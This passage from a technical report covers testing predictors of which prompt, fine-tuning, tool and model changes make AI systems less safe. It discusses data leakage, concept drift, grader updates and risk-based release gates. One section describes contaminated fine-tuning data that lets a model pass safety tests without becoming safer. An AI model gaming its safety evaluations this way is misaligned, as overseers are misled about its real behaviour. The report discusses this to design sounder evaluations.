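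A fixed delay only partly solves this. In the Apache study, a commit's label became available 50 commits later. Camel, the busiest project, averaged one commit every 4.9 hours, so its labels arrived after about ten days, less than the median delay in any project Cabral and colleagues studied. Varying the delay from 0 to 200 commits barely affected the scores, but 200 commits on Camel is only about six weeks.

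Tuning can leak the answer even when the data is split correctly by date. Tan and colleagues tried several ways of rebalancing their training data, each with many settings, and reported whichever gave the highest precision on the test data. Precision on Linux rose from 38.9 to 73.7 percent, with a recall of 0.9 percent. The higher figure represents about 14 correct flags out of 19, so the improvement could easily be luck. The team should choose settings on an earlier period and use the final test period once.

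### Related items on both sides of the split

A predictor can benefit from leakage without seeing anything from the future. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) describes finding this in his own work, after he didn't believe the ROC-AUC of 0.92 from an early model that predicted which lines of code would soon disappear.

Using the same model and data, he then compared three ways of splitting lines of code into training and test sets. The data came from 120 TypeScript projects, and the model predicted when developers would remove a line along with its file or in a large deletion. He measured concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when he split the lines by file, about 0.75 when he split them by the commit that added them, and 0.72 when he trained on the past and tested on the future.

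Every feature described a line at the moment someone added it. Lines from one commit share their surroundings, and when several of them later disappeared, about two thirds disappeared together. Splitting by file was a problem because it put some lines from a commit in the training data and others in the test data.

Even the 0.72 overstates typical performance, because it came from the best of five test periods. The lowest was 0.55, and the averages in his two samples were 0.63 and 0.67. Gurov was also predicting removal, not defects. When he predicted small local edits instead, the inflation was only about 0.06, so its size depends on the outcome being predicted.

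Changes to AI systems could easily have this problem. If a team can trace a regression only to a release of ten changes, all ten get the same label. A random split would then put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. The Prime Video study's random split has a similar weakness.

### Results that depend on the period

Testing on one later period avoids the worst errors but can still give misleading results. In *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) tested five methods for predicting which classes (units of Java code) contain defects in projects not used in training. They divided the releases of 14 open-source projects into six-month periods, trained only on earlier periods and left a gap of one period. They repeated the test with many dates and amounts of data.

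In one of the four set-ups, four of the methods had average F1 scores between 0.355 and 0.379, but each method's score had a standard deviation of 0.085 to 0.091 across test periods. The choice of period therefore mattered much more than the choice among these methods, and a researcher who tested a single period could have declared almost any of them the best.

The fifth method averaged 0.491 and came first in every set-up, although an earlier benchmark that did not account for time order had ranked it last of the five. Bangash and colleagues used only part of that benchmark's data, so time order may not be the reason for the reversal.

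Shifting base rates probably cause much of the variation. In Xerces, a Java library, 15 percent of classes were defective in version 1.3 and 74 percent in version 1.4, released four months later. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, varied at most about half as much as F1. These results are for classes rather than commits, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on changes to AI systems.

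### What happens when ordinary changes return

Some tests leave out most of the harmless changes. Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, examined predictors of commits that introduce security flaws. Earlier studies had tested such predictors only on commits that introduced or fixed a flaw. In practice, nobody could select those commits without already knowing which ones involve a flaw.

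Nguyen and colleagues added the ordinary commits back. On Linux, the test set grew from 2,613 commits to 157,961 but still contained the same 922 harmful ones. When the seven methods they could run on Linux were also trained on realistic data, they averaged a PR-AUC of 0.016, compared with 0.805 in the selective test.

Much of that fall is arithmetic, because precision depends on the base rate. Consider one predictor that catches 80 percent of harmful changes and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. The last row below uses Linux's overall ratio of one harmful commit to 217 others. These are the expected results for 10,000 changes:

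| Base rate | Harmful changes | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1 in 218 | 46 | 37 | 995 | 4% |

The predictor's ROC-AUC would be 0.85 in all three rows, almost exactly the average that the methods reached in the selective test on Linux.

Guessing would score a PR-AUC of 0.35 on the selective test set and about 0.006 on the realistic one, so an average of 0.016 on the latter is still two to three times better.

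But the predictors also got worse at ranking. Their average ROC-AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.641, and a change in the base rate alone can't cause that. Ordinary commits are probably harder to distinguish from harmful ones than repairs are. JITFine, which combines the standard features with a neural network, had one of the best PR-AUC scores in the selective test, at 0.885. In the realistic test its PR-AUC was 0.005, and its ROC-AUC of 0.497 was no better than chance. TLEL, an older method built from decision trees, did much better in the realistic test, with a ROC-AUC of 0.787.

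Nguyen and colleagues also tried rebalancing the training data and concluded that the gains were marginal. Their results on FFmpeg, a video-processing project, support this. Discarding clean commits until half the training examples were harmful raised the average PR-AUC only from 0.092 to 0.114, and duplicating harmful commits lowered it to 0.084.

On Linux, rebalancing the data by discarding clean commits raised the models' mean average precision from 0.016 to 0.062. Most of the gain came from two neural models, JITFine and DeepJIT, which rose from 0.005 to 0.122 and 0.160 respectively. Both had failed completely before rebalancing, and their new scores are still poor.

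Even these results may be slightly inflated. The researchers split the commits by date, but they labelled the whole history using repairs known by September 2024 and describe no gap between the training and test periods. Some training labels probably come from repairs that developers made after the test period began, the labelling error that Tan and colleagues identified.

### Leakage paths in changes to AI systems

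#### Near-duplicate prompts

Teams often copy text between prompts. If a company pastes the same safety paragraph into the prompts of 20 agents, it has 20 recorded changes with nearly the same features and probably the same outcome. A random split will almost certainly put some copies in the training data and others in the test data. The predictor can then score well by recognising the paragraph.

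No one appears to have measured this for prompts. The closest evidence concerns source files, most of which survive from one release to the next. *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that gives every file the label it had in the previous release. On Lucene, the rule had an F1 of 0.73 and a random forest had 0.72. The rule matched or beat the forest's F1 on all six projects in the comparison, although the forest had a better ROC-AUC (0.888 against 0.793 on Lucene).

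Sorting by date does not solve this problem, because the test was already in time order. The weakness appears only in the files whose label changed, where six conventional models had F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.25. Language models that read only the edit did no better at detecting regressions, which matters most here. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the best overall F1 of these, 0.70, but caught none of the 25 files that went from clean to defective. That model is old now, but its result shows that a good overall score can hide a complete failure to detect regressions.

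#### Safety tests in the fine-tuning data

If a fine-tuning dataset contains the requests from the safety test, along with good refusals, the model may learn those answers without becoming safer in general. The before-and-after test then wrongly labels the change "clean". *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that training metrics would not reveal this, since they look the same for a contaminated model as for one that has really improved.

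*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how training on test data affects capability scores, using two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 percent on six maths and science tests. The version trained on about 13,700 examples, including three copies of all six tests, averaged 53.3 percent. No comparable measurement seems to exist for safety tests. *SDEval* (2025), on the safety of models that also process images, mentions that fine-tuning data may resemble evaluation tasks but does not measure the effect.

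Searching the training data for exact copies of test items is a start, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that paraphrases and exposure to a solution template may also affect scores. A better check is to write new test items after the team has collected its training data. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10 percent of both the old and new items before fine-tuning, and to 4 percent of the old items and 15 percent of the new ones afterward. The old items alone would show an improvement, even though the model had regressed.

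#### Features computed from the labelling tests

Some features come from running the model, such as its unsafe rate before the change. The label often depends on the same measurement, because a regression is measured as the rate after the change minus the rate before it. If the measured rate before the change happens to be unusually low, a harmless change looks like a regression.

The effect can be large. Suppose a set of changes makes no difference, every version has a true unsafe rate of 10 percent, and the team sends 100 requests before and after each change. Each measured rate has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 3 points. If B is the measured rate before and A the rate after, the covariance between B and the difference A − B is −σ². Their standard deviations are σ and √2·σ, so their correlation is

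−σ² / (σ × √2·σ) = −0.71.

If the team uses the same measurement of the starting rate for both the feature and the label, a predictor would learn that a low starting rate strongly predicts regressions. This pattern would also appear in the test data, even if the true rate never changed between versions and the pattern was entirely noise. Variation in the true rates weakens the correlation but does not remove it. The team can avoid the problem by measuring the starting rate twice, once for the feature and once for the label. A short probe of the new version can also be a feature, provided the team will run it before every release and does not count its replies towards the label.

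No one has published a measurement of this leak for changes to AI systems, though two examples from other fields come close. In one dataset that Wang, Qu and colleagues audited, the task was to predict each country's pattern of trade for a year. The test supplied that year's trades before each prediction, so a program that only added them up scored perfectly. VCCFinder, one of the predictors that Nguyen and colleagues tested, uses the number of *future* changes to a file as a feature. If someone later repairs a flaw in the same file, that number is at least one. Even with this feature, VCCFinder had a PR-AUC of only 0.013 on Linux.

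#### A language model that already knows the outcome

If a language model is used as the predictor, its training data may include reports of the failure. Asking a current model whether the three lines in Grok's prompt were risky would mostly test its recall of the news coverage. The same problem applies to old bugs whose fixes are public.

The available measurements, which come from related tasks, suggest that leakage has a small effect. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) tested language models on separating commits that mix several purposes. On 300 commits made after the release of DeepSeek-V3, accuracy with a plain prompt was 57 percent for C# and 55 percent for Java, compared with 60 and 59 percent on the older benchmark. Differences this small could be due to chance.

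In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired a larger share of the compiler bugs that developers fixed after the models' release than of recent bugs overall. The comparison is weak because the newer bugs may have been easier, and because experts rejected every patch from one of the two harnesses even though the patches had passed the tests. Risse and Böhme's bug-tracing agent also did well on repairs newer than its model's training data.

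None of these experiments asked a model to predict whether a change would cause harm. That task may be more vulnerable to leakage, since the answer is a single fact that a model could remember from an incident report. A safe test uses only failures that became public after the model's training ended, with web search switched off.

### A test protocol

1. Freeze the information date. For each prediction, the team picks a date and uses only features, training labels and a predictor that existed by then. For example, predictions from 1 July could use changes made up to 31 March, with labels as they stood on 30 June. The test would cover changes from July to September, labelled with everything known at the end of the following March. This requires dated copies of the labels, because people revise them after an investigation.

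2. Group related changes. All changes from one release belong on the same side of the split, and so do copies of the same edit, an edit and its later reversal, and fine-tunes on overlapping data. If a group crosses the boundary between training and test periods, the team can drop the earlier members from the training data. It should also report results separately for changes whose outcome differs from that of the most similar earlier change.

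3. Keep the natural base rate in the test data. Rebalancing the training data is fine. If labelling every harmless change costs too much, the team can label a random sample and weight it. In the first section's example, the predictor caught 30 harmful changes and wrongly flagged 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A sample of 100 harmless changes would contain about 10 false alarms, each standing for 9.5. With the weights, precision is 30/(30 + 95) = 24 percent, while the raw counts would suggest 75 percent.

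4. Test on later releases. After the first test, the team moves all the dates forward by a few months, retrains and repeats the test. It should fix the features, the settings and the threshold before looking at each new period.

5. Compare with a size-only baseline. For prompts, this could be a ranking by the number of words added. The baseline has to go through the same test, since the Apache results suggest that random splitting flatters a complicated model more than a simple one. Because prompts change gradually, a rule that repeats the outcome of the most similar earlier change makes a useful second baseline.

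6. Report the spread. The team should publish the result for every test period along with the average. With 200 test changes and a base rate of 5 percent, there are only 10 harmful ones. Catching 7 of them gives a recall of 70 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. The labels add further uncertainty for fine-tunes, because Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up caused surprisingly large variation in safety results.

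Related changes make the true interval wider still. When Gurov accounted for the dependence between lines in the same project, the confidence intervals for his features' effects became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. A team can account for this by calculating the interval from resampled whole releases instead of single changes. It can also repeat the calculation without the largest incident. In one of Gurov's test periods, a single project supplied more than a third of the deletions, and leaving it out lowered the concordance from almost 0.7 to about 0.6.

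## Keeping the predictor current when models, tools and graders change

A predictor that did well on last year's changes can fail on this year's because the link it learned between features and failures may no longer hold, a problem called concept drift. Cabral and Minku distinguish three kinds, which can occur together. Here x stands for a change's features and y for its label. The prompt examples are invented.

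| What shifts | Symbol | Example with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of changes | p(x) | Engineers start using an automatic optimiser, and the typical edit grows from 15 words to 400 |
| The base rate | p(y) | The agent starts handling refunds, and twice as many prompt edits cause a failure |
| The link between features and failure | p(y given x) | Adding "be brief" was harmless on the old model but makes the new one drop safety warnings |

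The base rate is an average over all kinds of change, so it depends on the mix of edits as well as on how often each kind fails. Suppose small edits fail 2 percent of the time and large ones 12 percent. If 20 percent of edits are large, the base rate is 4 percent. If 60 percent are large, it is 8 percent, even though neither kind fails more often than before. A team whose failure rate doubles should therefore check the mix of edits before attributing the increase to the model.

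### How fast a code predictor ages

McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied 37,524 changes in Qt and OpenStack, two fast-moving open-source projects. They split each history into periods of three or six months, trained models on successive periods and tested them on later ones. A year after training, the models' ROC-AUC and calibration had both worsened considerably. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For example, a 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the change turns out harmful and 0.09 if it turns out clean.

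Feature importance also fluctuated. In OpenStack models trained on a single quarter, the size of a change accounted for 3 to 37 percent of the explanatory power, and its code-review record (such as the number of revisions and comments) for 2 to 59 percent. Early models tended to underestimate the later importance of size and overestimate that of review. McIntosh and Kamei advise retraining on data from the last three months. For longer-term quality plans, they recommend at least six months of data, because feature importance fluctuates less over longer periods.

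The OpenStack models' ROC-AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.34 after a year. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) suspected that some of the instability came from bugs that no change in the project had caused. They classified all 1,880 bug reports by hand and found 212 with outside causes, such as a change in an external library. When they stopped blaming commits for these bugs, the drop after a year was 0.08 to 0.19.

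Both ranges compare a model's later score with its score on the quarter it was trained on, which will usually be flattering. A fairer comparison tests an old model and a fresh one on the same quarter. The heat maps that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues published allow this:

| Test quarter | Trained on the previous quarter | Trained a year before the test | Cost of age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
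| 6 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Using a year-old model reduced performance substantially early in the project but by only two points later. Much of the reported loss appears in the first quarter after training, so retraining more often would not recover it.

*Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?* (Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the original result on Qt and OpenStack, but found that old models predicted about as well as new ones on about 218,000 changes in Eclipse JDT, Eclipse Platform, Mozilla and PostgreSQL. This held for both random forests and logistic regression, although the importance of the features still fluctuated. The paper notes that these four projects do not evolve rapidly, which may explain the difference. AI systems that get a new base model several times a year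 are probably more like Qt and OpenStack, but nobody seems to have run this test on them.

Training on the whole history instead of the last six months raised ROC-AUC by one or two points on all four projects. The Brier score improved on two and got slightly worse on the other two. Jahanshahi and colleagues also tried a compromise, sampling more heavily from recent periods. With five periods, they kept all of the newest, 80 percent of the one before, then 60, 40 and 20 percent. Of the three approaches, this sampling gave the best Brier scores, with little difference in ROC-AUC.

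### Late labels can reinforce an outdated rule

Cabral and Minku examined predictors that learn continuously from ten open-source projects, with labels assigned by the waiting-time scheme. One rule, learned from Tomcat, flagged changes that spanned several directories and touched files with roughly four to eight previous developers. The predictor learned it from 13 examples, 12 of them harmful. Over the next five years, only one new change matched the rule, but the predictor received another 107 matching examples, nearly all harmful, because developers were still finding bugs in old changes.

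Then the mix of changes shifted. In one quarter, 95 of the 111 changes the rule flagged were clean. Late labels had kept strengthening the rule after developers stopped making the kind of change it covered. By the time they made such changes again, most were harmless. A similar rule in Camel flagged 200 changes in one quarter, and 167 were clean. The true probabilities are unknown, so this is strong evidence of drift but not proof.

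A predictor's average performance hides the periods when it performs poorly. On the Brackets project, the best existing method had an average G-mean of 64 percent, with a standard deviation over time of 19 points. A team that saw only the average would not know whether the predictor was working in a given month.

Automatic drift alarms have the same weakness if they depend on labels. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) tested alarms on general data streams with delayed labels. Those that monitored prediction errors often missed the drift or detected it only after the model had recovered. On one synthetic stream, an alarm worked well only when people labelled more than a quarter of the items and the delay was under 200 time steps. An alarm that monitored the features needed no labels and detected the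 drift promptly.

Monitoring the predictor's input features can also reveal drift that doesn't show up in the base rate. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, summarised code changes from ten projects with principal curves (smooth lines through the middle of the data) and found such drift.

### Throwing away old data

Training only on a recent window of data to avoid outdated rules often makes predictions worse. Cabral and Minku report results for one learning method with and without a sliding window. The window lowered the average G-mean in eight of the ten projects, including drops of about 23 points in both Camel and Broadleaf. It raised the average in the other two, by 8 points in Spring Integration and 4 in NPM.

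A short training window contains few harmful examples, and old patterns can become relevant again. *Post Deployment Recycling of Machine Learning Models* explores keeping old predictors and choosing the most suitable one for each new change, using data from eight Apache projects. This could make sense for an AI team when a supplier releases a model that behaves like an earlier one, but choosing the wrong predictor would add errors.

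### Correcting the predictor before labels arrive

Cabral and Minku designed a method that reacts to the predictor's own outputs. It assumes that most changes are clean, so a sudden rise in flags probably means that an outdated rule has become active. The steps are:

1. Score each new change, recording 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag.
2. Calculate the share of flags among the last 100 changes, and smooth it by averaging the last 100 values of that share.
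3. Compare the result with a band around a target. With a target of 0.4 and an allowed deviation of 0.2, the lower limit is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the upper limit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.
4. If the share is too high, sample recent changes that have no label yet, treat them as clean and train on them until the share falls to the target. Some of these assumed labels will be wrong, but most changes are clean.
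5. If the share is too low, train on known harmful changes, favouring recent ones, until it rises to the target.
6. Wait for 30 more changes before making another correction. The predictor keeps learning from real labels throughout.

Compared with the best earlier method, this raised the average G-mean in seven of the ten projects, by at most about 3 points. The gains were larger during the bad periods, such as Tomcat's, when the G-mean rose from 42 to 53 percent. Performance also varied less over time in most projects.

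However, recall on harmful changes fell in eight of the ten projects, for example from 64 to 56 percent in NPM. The method mainly reduced false alarms, and a safety team may prefer extra false alarms to missing more harmful changes.

The method could also fail on AI systems. If a company gives 20 agents write access in one week, a good predictor should flag many of those changes. The correction would treat the extra flags as errors and train the predictor to ignore such changes. The opposite problem arises when a supplier replaces the model but the engineers keep making the same kinds of edit. A predictor that doesn't use the model version as a feature would flag the same share as before, so nothing would trigger a correction.

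### Online prediction in 2026

KG-Commit, the 2026 predictor by Hesamolhokama and colleagues, stores a project as a graph that links commits, files and authors, the structure of the code, and the meaning of commit messages and edits. Each new commit updates only the parts of the graph it touches. In a test on 11 Apache projects, with commits processed in order and labels delayed, KG-Commit had an average macro-F1 of 0.704, compared with 0.674 for JITLine, the best competing predictor. Its ROC-AUC was also higher, at 0.809 against 0.792, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

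Two of the system's components estimate risk directly from neighbouring parts of the graph and never need refitting. On their own they scored 0.641, so the full system still depends on models that need refitting. Processing a commit takes about 1.3 seconds, a negligible time compared with a safety test.

In the same study's comparison of fixed and refitted models, refitting helped a model that used only the number of added lines nearly as much as it helped boosted trees. Refitting can't alter how a one-feature model ranks changes, so it can improve only the model's probabilities and the point at which it flags a change. Part of the gain may come from the two tests covering different periods. Still, the result suggests that a team with few labels should first correct the overall risk level, which takes far less data than relearning every feature's effect.

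### When the supplier changes the model

When a team builds on someone else's model, an update to that model causes drift in how the predictor's features relate to failures. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, an early case study on toxic text detection by Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), found that updates to a model behind an API could reduce a prompt's performance and affect which prompt design to choose.

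Newer measurements show that a supplier's own safety results could be misleading. In the chemistry test described earlier, GPT-5.5 was far safer than GPT-5.2 on its own but more dangerous inside the CACTUS harness.

The team should record each update as a separate change and add the model's exact version to the predictor's features. It is unclear how much it hurts a predictor to attribute problems with outside causes to a project's own changes. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues found that removing bugs with outside causes from the original data raised ROC-AUC by 1 to 16 points. When they added the same bugs to fully cleaned data, ROC-AUC fell by up to 3 points in some models and rose by up to 3 in others.

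A supplier may also update a model without announcing it. To catch this, the team can send a fixed set of requests every day and compare the replies with earlier ones. The set should include borderline requests, because a model that refuses everything on the list both before and after an update will show no difference.

### When the agent gets new kinds of tools

New tools mainly shift the mix of changes, but they can also push features outside the range the predictor has seen. Suppose every past change involved agents that could write to at most two systems, and a new platform lets an agent write to twelve. A decision tree would give the new agent the same score as one that can write to two systems, because it learned no split above two. Logistic regression with a weight of 0.5 per system would add 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds of a failure by about 148. The past data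 support neither prediction, so the team can use a range check to find such changes and test them directly instead of relying on the score.

### When the grader changes

Most safety labels for AI systems come from an automated grader, usually another language model. If the supplier updates the grader or the team rewrites its instructions, the measured unsafe rate can change even if the system does not. The effect can be large. In the expert-removal study, two graders disagreed widely about the same Qwen3 replies.

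To separate the two causes, the team needs the old version's stored outputs. Write U(v, g) for the share of version v's outputs that grader g labels unsafe, with 1 for old and 2 for new. Then

U(v₂, g₂) − U(v₁, g₁) = [U(v₂, g₂) − U(v₁, g₂)] + [U(v₁, g₂) − U(v₁, g₁)].

The first bracket is the change in the system as the new grader sees it. The second is the effect of replacing the grader. In this invented example, each version answered the same 500 requests:

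| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version's stored replies | 40 unsafe (8.0%) | 65 unsafe (13.0%) |
| New version's replies | 42 unsafe (8.4%) | 70 unsafe (14.0%) |

The dashboard would show a jump from 8 to 14 percent. Regrading the old replies shows that 5 of those 6 points came from the grader and 1 from the system. McNemar's test can also compare graders instead of versions. If 30 stored replies went from safe to unsafe and 5 went the other way, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 2 times in 100,000.

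Regrading shows that the graders differ, but people have to label a sample of replies to determine which grader is right, starting with the replies on which the graders disagree. The team should also run the old grader on the new version's replies while that grader is still available. If one grader's scores show an improvement and the other's show a regression, the cause may be a new writing style, such as longer answers, and only human labels can show which result is correct. For agents, the stored record has to include tool calls and their results, since the final message may not mention a harmful action.

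A new grader also affects the predictor's training labels. Suppose a past prompt edit raised the true unsafe rate from 4 to 8 percent, and the team labels an edit a regression if the measured rate rises by at least 3 points. A grader that catches 60 percent of unsafe replies would measure a rise from 2.4 to 4.8 percent, or 2.4 points, so the team would not label the edit a regression. With a grader that catches 90 percent, the measured rise would be 3.6 points, and the team would label the same edit a regression. If old labels come from the first grader and new ones from the second, the predictor will learn that recent edits are riskier.

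The remedy for a grader change is to regrade the stored outputs from past system changes with the new grader and recalculate their labels. For 200 changes with 500 replies before and after each, this takes 200,000 gradings but no new runs of the system. Regrading doesn't correct labels that came from incidents or user reports. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much grader changes distort a regression predictor.

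### Borrowing data from other teams

A team with a short history can train on changes from other projects. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues tried this with 11 open-source projects in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (2015) and found it useful for projects with little data. Cabral and Minku report that, in later research on continuously updated predictors, outside data helped throughout a project's life and could reduce sudden drops in performance. They also cite a study of 14 mobile apps, one with only 193 changes, in which measures of a change's size and spread were among the most useful features.

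As the earlier comparisons showed, borrowed data slightly lowers most predictors' ROC-AUC, and the effect of a feature such as experience can reverse between projects.

For AI systems, the most useful data to borrow probably comes from teams that use the same model in a similar harness, since a harness's effect depends on the model. Fine-tuning scores only sometimes transfer between models, so they also need checking first. A team can test borrowed data on its own labelled changes and keep the data only if it improves predictions on later changes.

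### When labels take longer than the model lasts

If a team makes one prompt change a day, waits 90 days before calling a change "clean" and gets a new base model every 60 days, it will never have a "clean" label from its current model. For the first 30 days after a new model arrives, the newest "clean" labels come from two models back, and for the next 30 they come from the previous model. Only "harmful" labels can arrive less than 90 days after a change.

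Faster labels alone would not solve this. Each model sees only 60 changes, and at a base rate of 5 percent about three are harmful. Three examples can't show which features have changed their effect. These are the main options:

| Response | What the team gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old predictor | A ranking from the first day | Wrong wherever the new model reverses an effect |
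| Wait 30 days instead of 90 | Clean labels from the current model in the second half of its life | In the earlier example with ten delays, half of the harmful changes would first count as clean |
| Correct from the predictor's outputs | No labels needed | At one change a day, a window of 100 changes is longer than the model's life |
| Borrow from nine teams on the same model | 600 changes per model instead of 60 | The labels still take 90 days |
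| Stay on each model for 180 days | Mature labels during the last 90 days | The supplier may withdraw the model sooner |
| Rerun past changes on the new model | New labels within days | Computing cost, and only for failures that the tests can detect |

Rerunning past changes is the most promising option, because the team gets labels for the current model without waiting for new changes. The team takes an old edit, runs the prompts from before and after it on the new model, and compares the unsafe rates. Sixty past edits with 300 runs per version would take 36,000 runs. The team can oversample edits that caused regressions in the past, as long as it weights the results back to the natural base rate.

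The timing of these tests matters too. Castellani and colleagues labelled at four times the normal rate just after a detected drift, then at half the normal rate until the total matched that of a constant rate. This improved accuracy considerably. Over 60 days, their formula sets the higher rate for 60 × 0.5/3.5 = 8.6 days. A team that can rerun an average of one edit a day would do about 34 in the first nine days and 26 over the rest of the period. If the update is announced, the team can start on the day the new model arrives, without waiting for a drift alarm.

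Results from reruns on a new model can adjust the old estimates without replacing them. One simple rule gives n new results a weight of n/(n + k), where k is larger if the effect has been stable across past models. Suppose removing a safety instruction raised the log-odds of a regression by 1.0 on earlier models, and ten reruns on the new model give an estimate of 3.0. With k = 30, the new results get a weight of 10/40, so the combined estimate is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 1.5. If 90 reruns gave the same result, the combined estimate would be 2.5.

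## Turning a risk score into a release decision

A risk score improves safety only if somebody acts on it, for example by delaying a release or running more tests. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case, a model at Meta that estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident. During sensitive periods, Meta blocks changes that score above a threshold. The engineer who wrote the change can wait, revise it, or ask a manager to approve it.

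### Meta's diff risk score

Meta adjusts the threshold according to staffing and usage. On weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, the gate holds the riskiest 5 percent of changes. Around Black Friday, when usage is high, it holds the riskiest 50 percent. At an intermediate level, it holds 10 percent.

The production model was a logistic regression with about a dozen features, which Meta's engineers picked from nearly 100. Besides standard features such as the number of files changed, it used more specific ones, such as whether the same file had already been involved in an incident and whether the code belongs to a critical service. Abreu and colleagues trained the model on 855,282 changes and tested it on 181,052 later ones, of which 305 (0.17 percent) had caused severe incidents. Meta's experts review every such incident and identify its trigger, so these labels are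 probably much more reliable than SZZ's.

They also tried three language models. StarBERT had learned from Meta's internal documents and code changes, iCodeLlama-34B from its code, and iDiffLlama-13B from its code and past changes. "Tuned" models had further training on changes labelled 1 if they caused an incident and 0 if they did not. For the two Llama models, the risk score is the probability that the model outputs "1". The table shows the share of severe incidents each model would have caught:

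| Model | Riskiest 5% held | Riskiest 10% held | Riskiest 50% held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, tuned | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, untuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, untuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The tuned iDiffLlama caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as logistic regression at the three levels. The untuned models did worse than logistic regression at every level, so being able to read code was not enough. At the 10 percent level, the tuned iDiffLlama caught about 129 incidents and logistic regression about 85. A paired test would give p of about 0.003 even if the two had caught entirely different incidents. The advantage also held in a second part of Meta, where the shares of incidents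 caught at that level were 39.4 and 26.3 percent.

Nearly all the held changes were harmless. At the 10 percent level, logistic regression would hold about 18,100 changes to catch 85 harmful ones, or about one in every 213 held. With the tuned iDiffLlama, the rate would be one in 140. An incident counted as caught if the gate would have held the change, but nobody checked whether an extra review would have found the fault.

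The score was better at recognising safe changes. The half of changes with the lowest logistic regression scores caused only 15.4 percent of the incidents, and Meta now uses the score mainly to relax its code freezes. In a 2025 account, Meta reports that engineers released more than 10,000 changes during a 2024 partner event with "minimal production impact", but it gives no incident count. A freeze would previously have blocked these changes. At the 2023 rates, 10,000 ordinary changes would cause about 17 severe incidents, and 10,000 from the safer half would cause about five. Meta's claim of minimal impact is plausible, but there was no comparison group.

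Meta lists 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers. It has also built models that score configuration changes, another large source of its incidents. These models are the closest industrial precedent for scoring prompts and tool settings, but Meta says this work is at an earlier stage and gives no results.

Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) built *DRS-OSS*, an open-source version that posts a risk label on proposed changes in GitHub. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on older commits from Apache projects and tested it on newer ones. They report that holding the riskiest 5, 10 and 30 percent of commits would catch 31.5, 50.3 and 86.4 percent, respectively, of those that introduced bugs.

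At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different data than the others. The paper's precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 19 percent of the test commits were harmful. Even a perfect ranking could then place only 26 percent of the harmful commits in the top 5 percent of all commits.

### A gate for a smaller team

Suppose a team makes 400 changes a quarter, 8 of them harmful, and has a predictor as good as Meta's logistic regression. These are the expected results:

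| Risk score | Changes | Harmful changes | Chance that each is harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest 5% | 20 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| Next 5% | 20 | 0.7 | 3.7% |
| Next 40% | 160 | 4.5 | 2.8% |
| Lowest 50% | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6% |

Holding the 10 percent of changes with the highest risk scores would catch an average of 2.2 harmful changes with logistic regression, or 3.4 with the rates of the tuned iDiffLlama. Five or six would still be released. Logistic regression would also have a 7 percent chance of catching none in a given quarter. A real team would probably do worse, because Meta trained its models on nearly 2,000 incidents and no one has shown that prompt or tool changes are equally predictable.

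The score therefore can't replace a minimum test for every change. Suppose a full safety test finds 80 percent of regressions and a short one finds 50 percent. Fully testing only the 40 held changes would find 1.8 of the 8 regressions. Giving every change the short test would find 4.0. Giving the held changes the full test and the rest the short test would find 4.7. The short test provides most of the protection, and the score adds a smaller but useful amount. Neither test would catch a harm it doesn't measure, like the sycophancy that forced OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

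### Setting the threshold from costs

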